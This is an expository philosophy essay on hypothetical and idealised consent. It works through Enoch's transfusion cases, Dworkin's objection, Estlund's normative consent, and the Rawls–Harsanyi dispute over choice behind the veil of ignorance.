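# Hypothetical and Idealised Consent as a Standard for Acting on Someone's Behalf

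## What hypothetical consent is and what it must specify

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person did not give but would give under stated conditions. In the standard example, a patient arrives in an emergency room unconscious, and a blood transfusion will save her life. Doctors ordinarily need permission for a transfusion, but she cannot give or refuse it. Most people think the doctors may go ahead, and the intuitive reason is that she would have agreed if she had been awake.

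Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares this case with two others. In one, a man is about to step on to a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander who shares no language with him holds him back, thinking that the man would change his plans if he knew. In the other, a state claims authority over citizens who never accepted it, on the ground that they would have done so had they been rational. The reasoning looks the same in all three cases, but each requires us to imagine a larger change in the person. We imagine the patient simply awake, and the man at the bridge aware of the danger, although he is objecting at the time. We have to imagine the citizen reasoning better than he does, perhaps much better.

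### Kinds of consent

Actual consent is permission a person really gave, in words or by conduct. A patient who signs a form before an operation gives it in words. Consent by conduct is usually called tacit consent. In the classic example, from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), someone who merely travels on a country's highway thereby agrees to obey its laws for as long as the journey lasts. Even if travelling on a road does not amount to consent, Locke's claim is about something the traveller did. For this reason, *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) classes tacit consent as a kind of actual consent and warns against confusing it with hypothetical consent.

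Stark also warns against confusing hypothetical consent with actual consent to something that would happen in a hypothetical situation. If a woman promises her friend a lift to the airport in case the garage has not finished repairing his car, she has actually consented. A living will is also an actual decision, in which a healthy person accepts or refuses treatments in advance for a time when she may be unable to speak.

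People presume someone's consent when they treat him as agreeing until they have evidence that he does not. Enoch mentions the case of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. Whoever does this presumes that the passenger would not mind. Presumed and hypothetical consent are easy to confuse because people often presume what the other person would say. But a reasonable presumption can be false. If the unconscious patient would have refused, her hypothetical consent is missing even if the doctors reasonably presumed it.

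Idealised consent is hypothetical consent in which the imagined person is improved, for example by being better informed or more rational. The idealising conditions are the changes made to the person or the situation before asking whether the person would consent. The man at the bridge is a mild case, since the bystander appeals to what the man would accept if he knew one more fact. Imagining the patient awake also changes her, but it only restores an ability she normally has and leaves her beliefs and wishes the same.

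Most modern theories that derive political principles from an imagined agreement rely on idealised consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* calls them "doubly counterfactual". A theorist could ask what real citizens would say if surveyed, but theorists usually ask what better-informed or more impartial versions of those citizens would say, so both the survey and the people surveyed are imaginary.

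### The general form and its parts

Arguments from hypothetical consent share a form:

*An act towards person P is justified if P, under conditions C and asked question Q, would agree to it.*

The formula leaves nearly everything unspecified. It even uses P for both the person the act affects and the imagined person who answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two in its model of the social contract. In that model, imagined choosers select rules in a specified setting, and their choice gives real people a reason to comply only to the extent that the real people can share the choosers' reasons. A complete version of the standard has to settle at least six matters.

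1. Who does the agreeing. It might be the patient as she is, an improved version of her, or a reasonable stranger. It might also be an ideal adviser, meaning an imagined, better-informed version of a person who says what the actual person should want or do. An adviser and an improved patient can give different answers. A patient who already knew everything about her illness would have no use for a doctor's explanation, yet she would advise her uninformed self to ask for one.

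2. What that person knows and values. These are separate settings. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, takes away his choosers' knowledge of their own place in society (the veil of ignorance) and supposes that they all want "primary goods", the things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. For the patient, someone has to say whether she knows her prognosis, and whether she keeps her religion and her fears.

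3. The question and the options. "A transfusion or death?" may get a different answer from "a transfusion or a riskier treatment without blood?" The wording matters even when the act stays the same. Enoch reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, of an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. He would say yes to the loan and no to the unasked borrowing, and only the second is what the borrower is about to do.

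4. When the question comes. The patient might answer differently a year before the accident, on the day, or after recovering. Asking afterwards is tempting, because a grateful patient seems to settle the matter. Rawls shows why later acceptance cannot be enough. Suppose some psychological process could convert two people of different faiths to each other's beliefs against their will, and both sincerely embraced the result. Nobody would be entitled to put them through it.

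5. How several answers combine. A single patient raises no difficulty here, but a hospital's policy for all unconscious patients does. If every imagined person reasons alike, as Rawls's choosers do, one answer stands for all of them. If they differ, the theorist needs a rule, such as unanimity, a bargain or some way of adding up preferences, and the choice of rule can change the result.

6. What follows from a yes. It might remove an objection to the act, create a duty, or serve only as evidence that the act is a good idea.

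A version that leaves one of these open is under-specified if different ways of filling in the gap give different answers. The second item is the hardest to get right. Real people have false beliefs and biases, and there is little point in consulting an imagined person who shares them all. But if the imagined person is too unlike the real one, their answers no longer apply to the real person's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of perfectly informed and perfectly rational parties. If such parties would have no religious beliefs, they would take no interest in freedom of religion, which is one of the main things that actual citizens need their political principles to settle.

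### Three uses of an imagined yes

The sixth item needs more room, since philosophers have asked hypothetical consent to do three quite different jobs.

One role of hypothetical consent is to permit an act that would otherwise be wrong, as in the emergency room, where it stands in for the patient's signature. It might also weaken an objection without removing it. Enoch compares boxing, where someone who thinks the sport is wrong may still think that punching a willing opponent is less wrong than punching an unwilling one. Hypothetical consent might also work indirectly. On one account that Enoch considers, the doctors have a reason to save the patient whatever she would say, the lack of actual consent blocks that reason, and her hypothetical consent removes the block.

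Hypothetical consent can also be used to ground an obligation. A promise to meet someone for lunch creates a duty to turn up. Social contract theories apply a similar idea to a whole society, arguing that people must follow certain rules because suitably idealised people would have agreed to them. Stark distinguishes two uses of this imagined agreement. Some theorists use it to explain basic moral duties, such as telling the truth and not harming people. Hardly anyone thinks those duties depend on a person's actual consent, so the imagined agreement isn't a substitute for it. Others use the imagined agreement to justify principles that a state will enforce, and many people do think actual consent matters there. Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" applies most naturally to this second, political use. Many recent contract theorists claim only that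 the imagined agreement reveals what reasons people already have, not that it binds anyone.

The third job is to define what is good for someone, which need not involve anyone acting on her behalf. Because people want things that are bad for them and overlook things that are good, these theories define a person's good by what she would want under suitable conditions rather than by what she actually wants. Enoch, who rejects such theories of value, compares this approach to a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in good light, whatever it looks like to a particular person at dusk.

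A yes in one of these roles does not imply a yes in the others. A patient might agree that surviving would be good for her and still refuse the transfusion because her religion forbids it. Enoch points out that a religious prohibition can limit what a person may do without implying that breaking it would make her life go worse. A standard based on the patient's good could then support the transfusion even though a standard based on what she would permit ruled it out.

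### From the social contract to the hospital

The idea developed in political philosophy. Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, describes the founding of a state as a covenant made "as if every man should say to every man" that he gives up the right to govern himself, provided that the others do the same. In his chapter on parents, he finds an agreement even in infants, who owe obedience to whoever keeps them alive because "every man is supposed to promise obedience" to a person with the power to save or destroy him. Locke required actual consent, and used tacit consent to find it among people who had never expressly agreed to anything. Stark accordingly counts Hobbes as a theorist of hypothetical consent and Locke, more tentatively, as one of actual consent. Kant openly gave up the search for a historical event. His 1793 essay *Theory and Practice* calls the original contract "merely an idea of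 reason" and turns it into a test for legislators, under which a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. A law that reserves privileges for a hereditary ruling class fails, as does a war levy on some estate owners that spares others of the same class. A war tax that falls proportionately on everyone passes, even if the subjects think the war unnecessary. Requiring that a people *could* accept a law is much weaker than requiring that it *would*, and Kant says outright that a law may count as just when the people would probably vote it down.

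The contract tradition then went out of favour until Rawls revived it in the twentieth century and extended it from constitutions to the care of individuals. His choosers know that illness or injury may one day leave them unable to decide for themselves, so they authorise others to "do what we would do for ourselves if we were rational". These decision-makers must follow the person's settled preferences and interests so far as these are not irrational. If they don't know the person's preferences and interests, they fall back on primary goods.

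Medical law now contains similar provisions. According to DRZE's *Consent and dementia*, German doctors whose patient cannot consent must obtain consent from someone entitled to give it, unless a living will already permits or forbids the treatment, or the treatment is necessary and cannot wait. Article 372 of the Swiss Civil Code, in droit-bilingue.ch's translation, requires doctors to follow a patient's written instructions unless, among other exceptions, there is reasonable doubt that these still match the patient's "presumed will". Doubt about what a patient would want now can therefore override what the patient wrote. Many doctors and relatives also use substituted judgment, the rule that a decision for an incapacitated person should be the one that person would have made. Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, found arguments of this kind in court opinions as well as in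 bioethics.

### How one condition can reverse the verdict

Rawls writes "if we were rational", while the thought about the emergency patient was only "had she been conscious". These two conditions can lead to opposite answers in the same case. Suppose the woman on the trolley is a Christian Scientist whose faith, as Enoch tells the story, forbids transfusions. Had she been conscious, she would have refused. Had she been rational, she would have agreed, if we also assume that a rational person would not hold her faith.

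Even "rational" needs to be specified further. If it means only that a person chooses effective means to her own ends, the patient's refusal may be rational, because obeying her religion is one of those ends. Her answer becomes yes only if being rational also includes having beliefs and aims that stand up to good reasons. "Well informed" is ambiguous in the same way. The patient may already accept that the transfusion would save her life, so a full account of the medical facts need not change her answer, though learning that her religion is mistaken, if it is, might.

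It is unclear which side Rawls's own formula supports. It requires others to respect settled preferences "insofar as they are not irrational", and this preference is as settled as any, so the answer depends on whether a religious prohibition counts as irrational. His remarks on forced conversion suggest that he would not override the preference. He says that the choosers want to protect their final ends and beliefs, whatever these are, and he denies that paternalistic principles license assaults on a person's convictions. But a doctor who had only the phrase "what she would want if she were rational" could decide either way and believe that she had followed it.

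The patient in the original story, by contrast, has no objection to blood and presumably wants to live, so she would consent whether the doctors imagine her awake, informed or rational in either sense. They can treat her without deciding which of these they mean.

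## How an agreement that never happened could permit or oblige

Doctors who treat an unconscious patient because she would have agreed are relying on consent she never gave, and it is not obvious why that should change what they may do. Ordinary consent is an act that changes what others may do. In an example from *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022), a traveller who is late for a flight asks to borrow a car. When the owner says yes, the traveller loses his duty not to take it, although taking it might still be wrong for other reasons. Philosophers call the owner's ability a normative power, the power to change people's duties and permissions by an act such as agreeing or promising.

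### Dworkin's objection

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent is that nobody has actually used the power to permit or oblige by agreeing. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, raised it against Rawls's theory of justice. He observes that an actual contract is a reason to hold people to its terms whatever their motives for signing, and still a strong reason when someone miscalculated and signed a contract that is bad for him. A contract he merely would have signed provides no such reason, and Dworkin denies that it is a contract in even a weak sense. Enoch compares relying on one to offering a thirsty person water that would have been there under other conditions, or claiming a medal for a race one would have won.

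Dworkin's main example is a poker game. Halfway through a hand, two players discover that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would almost certainly have agreed if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks that pointing this out is a roundabout way of saying that the proposal is fair, since only a player with money at stake would object to it. If the player who refused could show that the proposal was unfair, he would not also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed to it.

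Dworkin then changes the player's motive. Suppose he would have agreed beforehand only because he badly wanted a game and his opponent insisted. If he had agreed, he would now have to give up the pot and could not complain of duress. Since nobody raised the matter, he keeps playing and can count himself lucky. His motives are the same either way, so the act of agreeing must make the difference.

Dworkin himself limits the objection. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, Dworkin accepts that this helps to justify giving it, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man already favoured the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. Dworkin contrasts this with a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, learns on Tuesday that it is valuable,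 and refuses to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A court could not fairly force him to sell at that price. Dworkin therefore objects to using an imagined agreement against someone who now refuses, but leaves room for it to help permit an act towards someone who cannot answer.

Dworkin also used imagined choices in his own theory of justice. Clayton (2015) explains in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin relied on a hypothetical insurance scheme to work out how to compensate people for disability, ill health or a lack of marketable skills. This need not be inconsistent, if the scheme is used to calculate what is fair and not treated as a policy that people have signed.

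### Whether the patient's reasons do all the work

The poker game suggests a second objection, which would also apply in the emergency room. The player's imagined agreement added nothing to the fairness that explained it. Similarly, the patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, fears death, or cares about people and projects she can return to only if she survives. These reasons seem good enough to justify giving her blood, so the doctors hardly seem to need her hypothetical consent as well.

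Enoch finds versions of this thought in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) and in articles by Thomas Hill and Gopal Sreenivasan. He turns it into what he calls the Transitivity Argument, which goes as follows for the patient.

1. The doctors may give the transfusion because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
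3. "Because" is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the doctors may give the transfusion because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Premise 1 is what defenders of hypothetical consent believe. To deny premise 2, they would have to say that nothing explains why she would agree. That is hard to believe, because we imagined her awake so that she could respond to the reasons she has.

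Premise 3 is less secure, since the word "because" may mean different things in the first two premises. The patient might agree only from a motive that is no good reason to have the transfusion. That motive would explain her answer, but it would not follow that it permits the doctors to do anything. Enoch thinks critics can avoid this problem by using the case of a citizen who would accept the state's authority if he were rational. Whatever makes acceptance rational, perhaps that life without a state would be terrible, is a good reason and seems to justify the state directly.

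Even if the argument succeeds, hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence of what is right. Enoch compares this to Christians asking themselves what Jesus would do. They need only think that his doing something would be a reliable sign that it is right, not that it is right because he would do it. But most people think that in the emergency room, the answer the patient would give also matters because it is hers.

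The two objections are stronger together. Jeremy Waldron distinguishes theories in which consent matters because it engages a person's will from those in which it matters because it shows what reasons the person has. He says that asking what people would accept, instead of what they do accept, moves us from the will to the reasons. Enoch uses this distinction to set up a dilemma. If hypothetical consent matters because of the patient's will, Dworkin's objection applies, since she has not exercised her will. If it matters because of her reasons, the doctors can appeal to those reasons without mentioning consent.

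### Awake and rational

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5, because one thing can depend on another and still play a role of its own. His model is scientific explanation. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, so philosophers call solubility multiply realisable. If a biological process depends on the substance dissolving, and any of those structures would have had the same effect, then the best explanation of the process is that the substance is soluble. Naming the particular structure would add irrelevant detail.

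Hypothetical consent might give permission whatever the reason behind it. The patient might agree because she fears death, because she loves life, because she always obeys doctors, because her family needs her or because she has work to finish. Suppose the doctors may treat her in roughly all the cases in which she would have agreed, and only in those, whatever her reason would have been. Then the fact that she would have agreed is what matters to whether they may treat her. We already think about actual consent in this way. People sign consent forms for good and bad reasons, and within limits the signature gives permission regardless.

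The reply also separates the patient's reasons from the doctors'. Her love of life is a reason for her to want the transfusion, but the doctors' permission to give it may depend only on the fact that she would have said yes, whatever her reason.

How well this reply works depends on the idealising conditions. It works for "had she been conscious", and for "had he known about the bridge", because we do not much care why the man would have turned back. It works less well for "had he been rational". To find out what someone would accept if he were rational, we first have to judge which reasons for accepting it are good, and the imagined agreement merely follows from that judgment. The reply can still work if "rational" means only choosing suitable means to one's ends, since many different ends could lead to the same agreement. It might also work if all that mattered was that the person had some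 good reason to agree.

Enoch shows that hypothetical consent could matter, if someone can describe conditions under which a person's consent would count whatever their reasons for giving it. He does not claim to have shown that it does matter.

### Five patients who need blood

Enoch next asks why actual consent matters. Hypothetical consent can stand in for it only if it serves the same purpose, a test he applies to idealisation in general. To find that purpose, he compares five patients who all need the same transfusion. Two are awake and refuse it, one because her religion forbids it and the other because he is terrified of needles. Two more are unconscious and would have refused for these same reasons. The fifth is the ordinary unconscious patient, who would have agreed. Enoch calls the religious patients Christian Scientists, though refusing transfusions is characteristic of Jehovah's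 Witnesses, but his argument works equally well for either faith.

He thinks the doctors may treat the ordinary unconscious patient and the unconscious needle-phobic. He is unsure about the other three, but he is confident that treating a believer is harder to justify than treating a needle-phobic, whether both are awake or both are unconscious.

Asking what the unconscious patients would say if awake does not explain the difference between them, because the needle-phobic man and the believing woman would both refuse. Asking what they would say if rational does not explain it either, since we can suppose that reason would cure him of his fear and her of her faith, and both would consent. Their later reactions, gratitude from him and distress from her, are a more tempting explanation, but Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if she woke up content. She might, because a religious prohibition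 need not make the outcome bad for her. And if both patients were going to be upset, Enoch would find it less troubling to hide the transfusion from the needle-phobic than from the believer.

On Enoch's account, the needle-phobic and the believer differ in how they relate to their own refusals. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The needle-phobic wants to avoid the needle, but he may also wish he could get rid of this desire, or at least that it would not decide what happens to him. The believer wants to refuse blood and wants to go on being someone who refuses it, so overriding her attacks something she regards as part of herself. Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, the side of autonomy concerned with living by one's own deep commitments.

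Hypothetical consent can serve this value if we imagine the person deciding only from the desires she identifies with. Imagining her awake is not enough. The patient with a needle phobia would refuse if he were awake, but Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him anyway. So the answer that counts is the one a patient would give if deep commitments decided it, and doctors would need to know much more about a stranger to predict that answer.

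It also revives the worry that hypothetical consent adds nothing, since the deep commitments may now provide all the justification. Enoch replies that these commitments too are multiply realisable. A different religion with the same rule would give the doctors the same reason to hold back. They do not have to believe the doctrine, and they respect the commitment because it is hers. To separate consent from commitment, Enoch adds a harder case, in which a sincere but weak-willed believer would give in and ask for blood when faced with death. If the man is awake and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctors should provide it. If he is unconscious, his deep commitments count against the transfusion, even though he would have consented to it.

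Enoch is not sure what the doctors should do then. He suspects that the man's case differs from both a steadfast believer's and that of a patient with no religious objection. If so, consent and commitment each matter. This is weak evidence that hypothetical consent matters independently, since it rests on a tentative intuition about an unusual patient. Enoch seems to recognise this. He says that if someone insists on treating the two accounts as rivals, he no longer cares which wins, because the one about deep commitments gives defenders of hypothetical consent most of what they wanted.

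### Having the final say

Consent can matter even when no deep commitment is at stake. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter, who worries about his health, refusing to pass it. He appreciates her concern, but he tells her that it is his body and his life and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, although salting his food is hardly a deep commitment. He objects because the decision belongs to him. Enoch calls this side of autonomy sovereignty, meaning having the final say.

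Hypothetical consent cannot provide sovereignty. If the decision is the father's and he has made it, what he would have decided under better conditions is irrelevant. His daughter may be right that he would give up salt if he thought more carefully about his blood pressure, but she would still be deciding for him if she acted on that.

With both values available, Enoch can account for all five patients.

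| Patient | Current answer | Answer if awake | What a transfusion would offend against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious believer | No | No | Sovereignty and non-alienation |
| Conscious needle-phobic | No | No | Sovereignty |
| Unconscious believer | None | No | Non-alienation |
| Unconscious needle-phobic | None | No | Neither, or very little |
| Ordinary unconscious patient | None | Yes | Neither |

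The fourth row is the least convincing. Enoch says that if the conscious needle-phobic passes out, the main problem with treating him is solved. But a minute earlier he was awake and refusing, and the decision was his. If sovereignty means having the final say, it is odd that he loses it by fainting. A living will depends on the opposite assumption, that a person's decision can still hold after he is unable to repeat it. Enoch's verdict is easier to accept if the patient never had a chance to refuse, and doctors can only predict what his fear would have made him say.

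Sex is the clearest case in which sovereignty comes first. When someone has refused, the fact that she would have consented under other conditions does not make it permissible to go ahead, even if her refusal came from a desire she disowns. Enoch allows for possible exceptions where there is no refusal, such as waking a long-term partner with a touch that would need actual consent between strangers. A transfusion also intrudes on the body, but he thinks it differs from sex because the doctors act for the patient's own good and have a powerful reason to do so. He also thinks her being unconscious makes a transfusion easier to justify, but certainly not sex.

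Enoch draws a similar conclusion about politics. A dictator might govern in full accord with everyone's deep commitments, which would count in favour of the arrangement, but the people would still have no say. Since political authority is largely a question of who decides, he thinks it is hopeless to base it on hypothetical consent. He suggests that contracts are also mainly about sovereignty, which may be why Dworkin's objection seems so persuasive.

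The colleague in Pallikkathayil's example, who resents that someone borrowed his book without asking, fits this account well. He minds that someone else decided for him, though he has no deep commitment against lending the book. That he would have agreed if asked does not remove this complaint. The unconscious patient would have no similar complaint against the doctors, because they could not ask her.

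Enoch suggests we might ask what an ideal adviser would want done to the colleague as he is, instead of what the colleague would say. An adviser who knew about the resentment would presumably tell the borrower to leave the book alone. Enoch uses the same approach for sex. A woman's adviser would have to consider whether she should have sex given that she has not actually consented, and would very plausibly say no, because having the final say about sex is among the things people care about most deeply. This gets both cases right, but only because the adviser knows that nobody has asked. It also means that ignoring a person's actual say can violate her deep commitments, so the two values are more closely connected than the table suggests. Enoch leaves open whether one of them is more basic than the other.

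Enoch developed the distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty in later work, including *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), he looks for a case that violates non-alienation but not sovereignty. A woman deeply committed to sexual modesty finds herself wanting to sleep with the man she is having a drink with, and takes the initiative. If the man goes along with it, he plainly respects her sovereignty, though perhaps not her deep commitments. Enoch admits that the case is murky.

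People who live under oppression sometimes come to accept it and even to want it. Enoch argues in the same article that when injustice has caused a preference in this way, choices based on it are less autonomous, so not every deep commitment serves non-alienation. Someone asking what a person would consent to would then have to know how she came by her commitments as well as what they are.

### Stark on a person's own reasons

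Stark gives hypothetical consent a more modest role, accepting that it cannot license one person to force another to do something. If she agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden and then refuses to pay, he has a right to the money. But if he weeds it unasked, he has no claim on her, even if he is right that she would have agreed to pay.

But an imagined agreement might justify things other than force. Stark suggests that hypothetical consent can show that a person has reason to follow a principle of her own accord. Basic moral duties need nothing more, since the theory is not meant to license enforcing them. For political principles, Stark separates whether a principle is justified from whether a particular person has to obey it. The government of Canada may be legitimate, for example, without an American at home having any duty to obey its laws. An imagined agreement can settle whether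 a principle is justified, but a state needs some further ground to enforce it, such as a natural duty to support just institutions.

Stark also answers the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. On the theories she defends, principles are just *because* idealised people would choose them, and nobody can identify the just ones without working out what such people would choose. Critics assume instead that these people would choose the principles because they are already just. Stark's answer depends on whether the theorist can defend the way he has set up the choice. It does not help the doctors, who do not think that surviving is good for their patient only because she would choose it.

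Her view implies that having a good reason to do something is very different from doing it willingly. In her example, if surgeons operate on a woman against her will, the woman has not had the operation voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it. Enoch reads Stark as holding that a person's hypothetical consent affects that person's reasons but does not directly affect how others may treat her. Doctors would then need some other justification for treating an unconscious patient, perhaps a general duty to save lives. That duty would explain why they may treat the ordinary patient, but not why they should hesitate to treat the believer, whose life is just as much in danger.

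### Estlund on refusals that do not count

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, makes the much bolder claim that people can acquire duties from an agreement they explicitly refused to make. He defines authority as the moral power to require someone to do something by telling them to. Many philosophers hold that nobody has authority over an adult who has not consented to it. They accept that consent can be void, for example when someone gives it under duress, but they treat refusal as always effective. Estlund sees no good reason for this difference, and suggests that refusal might also be void when it is wrong to refuse.

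Estlund imagines a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe refuses. It would be wrong of him not to agree, and Estlund finds it absurd that he should escape the duty to obey by being despicable. Estlund concludes that Joe is under her authority just as if he had accepted it. He calls this "normative consent", a form of hypothetical consent in which the idealising condition is that the person responds as morality requires. Estlund argues that the attendant need not have asked, since a refusal would have had no effect anyway.

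Enoch points out that this version is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument because its conditions include moral reasons. Sreenivasan raised the difficulty in a 2009 article on Estlund. If it would be wrong for Joe to refuse because people are injured and the attendant knows how to help them, those facts seem enough to explain why he should obey her, without appealing to his hypothetical agreement.

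Estlund anticipated the objection and denied that moral support is transitive. The facts about the crash make it wrong for Joe to refuse, and the wrongness of refusing puts him under authority, but in Estlund's view it does not follow that the facts alone would put him under authority. He points out that Joe can ask whether it would be wrong to refuse a new authority while believing that none yet exists. Enoch accepts that moral support is transitive but says that hypothetical consent can still make a moral difference of its own.

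To show that Joe's duty goes beyond a general duty to help, Estlund imagines the attendant making a small mistake by sending Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Unless the stakes were especially high, he should still obey, because she is in charge. This is the best evidence for real authority in the example, but weaker evidence that the authority comes from consent. A duty to help in an emergency may include following whoever is coordinating the rescue, even when they make minor errors, because the rescue would fail if everyone acted on their own judgment.

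Frank (2016), in *Against Normative Consent*, turns this kind of doubt into a dilemma. If I already have a duty to do exactly what I am supposed to agree to, such as not killing my neighbour for fun, my agreement adds nothing. If my duty is more general, such as lending the neighbours one of my garden tools every month, I can agree to lend a particular tool at a particular time. But because that choice is mine, nobody can say that I have in effect agreed to lend the hedge trimmer on Saturday. Applied to the state, the dilemma is that people either already have a duty to obey the law or have a looser duty that they could fulfil in some other way. Frank thinks Joe already has to obey the attendant if that is the best way to deal with the emergency, and that a promise from him would only reassure her. Edmundson (2011) objects more broadly that consent theories of political obligation, including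 Estlund's, have too few of the virtues that make consent valuable in everyday life.

Estlund does not apply his theory to everything that people ought to agree to. If a friend has often lent me his car and I wrongly refuse to lend him mine, he still may not take it. A wrongful refusal of sex is also fully effective. But a roommate who never allows any music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits that he has no general rule for distinguishing these cases, but he notes that ignoring a refusal in the first two would let someone interfere with another person's body or property. Authority is different because it only gives Joe a duty to obey, and does not by itself permit anyone to do anything to him. If this distinction is roughly right, doctors could not override a patient's refusal of a transfusion by arguing that she ought to have agreed.

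## What rational agents would agree to

Joe's duty to obey the flight attendant rested on the moral premise that it was wrong of him to refuse. A more ambitious kind of theory is meant to need no moral premise. It starts only from the assumption that people are rational and want to do well for themselves, and its conclusion is that real people ought to follow the rules that such people would all accept. If this worked, it would derive obligations from something much less disputed than morality.

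Rational agents might not agree on anything. A landowner would hold out for low taxes on land and his tenants for high ones. Rawls deals with this by keeping the parties from knowing who they are, so nobody can hold out for a private advantage. The philosopher David Gauthier lets them know exactly what they want and has them bargain.

### Rawls's case for protecting the worst-off

Rawls calls his imagined meeting the original position. The parties choose principles for the basic institutions of the society they will live in, and their choice must be unanimous and permanent. They want primary goods for themselves and feel neither envy nor benevolence towards one another. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says the veil of ignorance hides from them their class, their intelligence and strength, their idea of a good life, and even their "special psychological propensities", which would include a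 taste for gambling. They do know general facts about economics and psychology.

Rawls argues that rational agents would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that, under the difference principle, economic inequalities must make the least advantaged better off than they would be in any alternative economic system. For example, surgeons may earn more than porters if the higher pay improves the prospects of the least advantaged.

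The parties reach this agreement by using the maximin rule, under which they compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls does not recommend this rule for everyday decisions. He thinks it suits the original position because the parties have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular place in society. They can also secure a satisfactory minimum, so they care little about what they might gain above it, and some alternatives could have intolerable results. For example, a society that maximised total welfare might find it efficient to take away a minority's freedom.

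Rawls has another argument, which depends on the parties making an agreement and not just a choice. They have to agree in good faith, so they cannot accept principles that they would be unable to live by if things went badly for them. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment. Someone can rationally take a bet even if he would refuse to accept the loss, but a party to the original position must be able to go on supporting the rules from the bottom of society.

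These arguments are strong when the alternative is slavery, but much weaker when it is a society that protects basic liberties, guarantees everyone a decent minimum, and only then maximises average welfare, because nothing intolerable can happen there. Rawls eventually conceded part of this in his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, where he still preferred the difference principle but counted a principle with a guaranteed minimum among the reasonable alternatives.

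### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment before Rawls, in two papers from the 1950s, and reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) accepts the veil but rejects maximin. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Maximin forbids taking the Chicago job because the worst outcome is death in a plane crash, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job, and the same reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street.

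Harsanyi's own model begins with the difference between a preference and a moral judgment. A rich man who favours capitalism because it made him rich is only expressing a preference. To judge the system morally, he has to choose as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in it, from the best to the worst. With n positions, each has a probability of 1/n. A rational person, Harsanyi thinks, chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

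(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ

If a chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, his expected utility is the average utility of its members. A rational chooser will therefore always pick the society with the highest average, so the thought experiment yields a form of utilitarianism. He has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If he is judging a diet of fish for a student dormitory, he has to consider whether the students like fish.

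Rawls objects that the veil leaves the parties with no evidence for the figure 1/n. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if she loses. It would be silly to refuse both, and if you take the first bet, you are treating her chance of winning as at least one half. In the same way, he says, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. At most, this reply shows that a consistent chooser acts on some set of probabilities, and Harsanyi still has to explain why they should be equal. He appeals to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about them. In a footnote he also offers a purely moral reading, on which equal chances express the idea that everyone's interests start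 with the same weight.

Harsanyi adds cases in which he thinks the difference principle gives the wrong result. In one, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, because he is worse off. This is a weak objection, because Rawls intended the principle for a society's institutions, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Another of Harsanyi's cases is a stronger objection because it does concern institutions. An extremely expensive treatment would slightly help one severely disabled person, but society could pay for it only by denying many others a higher education. The difference principle seems to require the treatment.

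Rawls objected that Harsanyi's model treats a society as if it were a single person. Someone who takes a risk to improve her prospects enjoys the gain or bears the loss herself, but when a society accepts a worse bottom position for a higher average, some people get the gains and others the losses. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarians take "the principle of rational choice for one man" and apply it to everyone.

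### One choice with three answers

What the parties would agree to depends heavily on the rule they use to choose. Suppose, for example, that they can choose one of three societies, each with three positions that they are equally likely to occupy. The numbers measure welfare.

| Society | Worst position | Middle position | Best position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 19 | 13 |
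| C | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

Under maximin, the parties would choose A, since its worst position is at 10, compared with 4 in B and 8 in C. If they wanted the highest average, they would choose B. They might instead want the highest average among societies in which nobody falls below 7. That rules out B, and they would choose C because its average is 12, compared with 10 in A.

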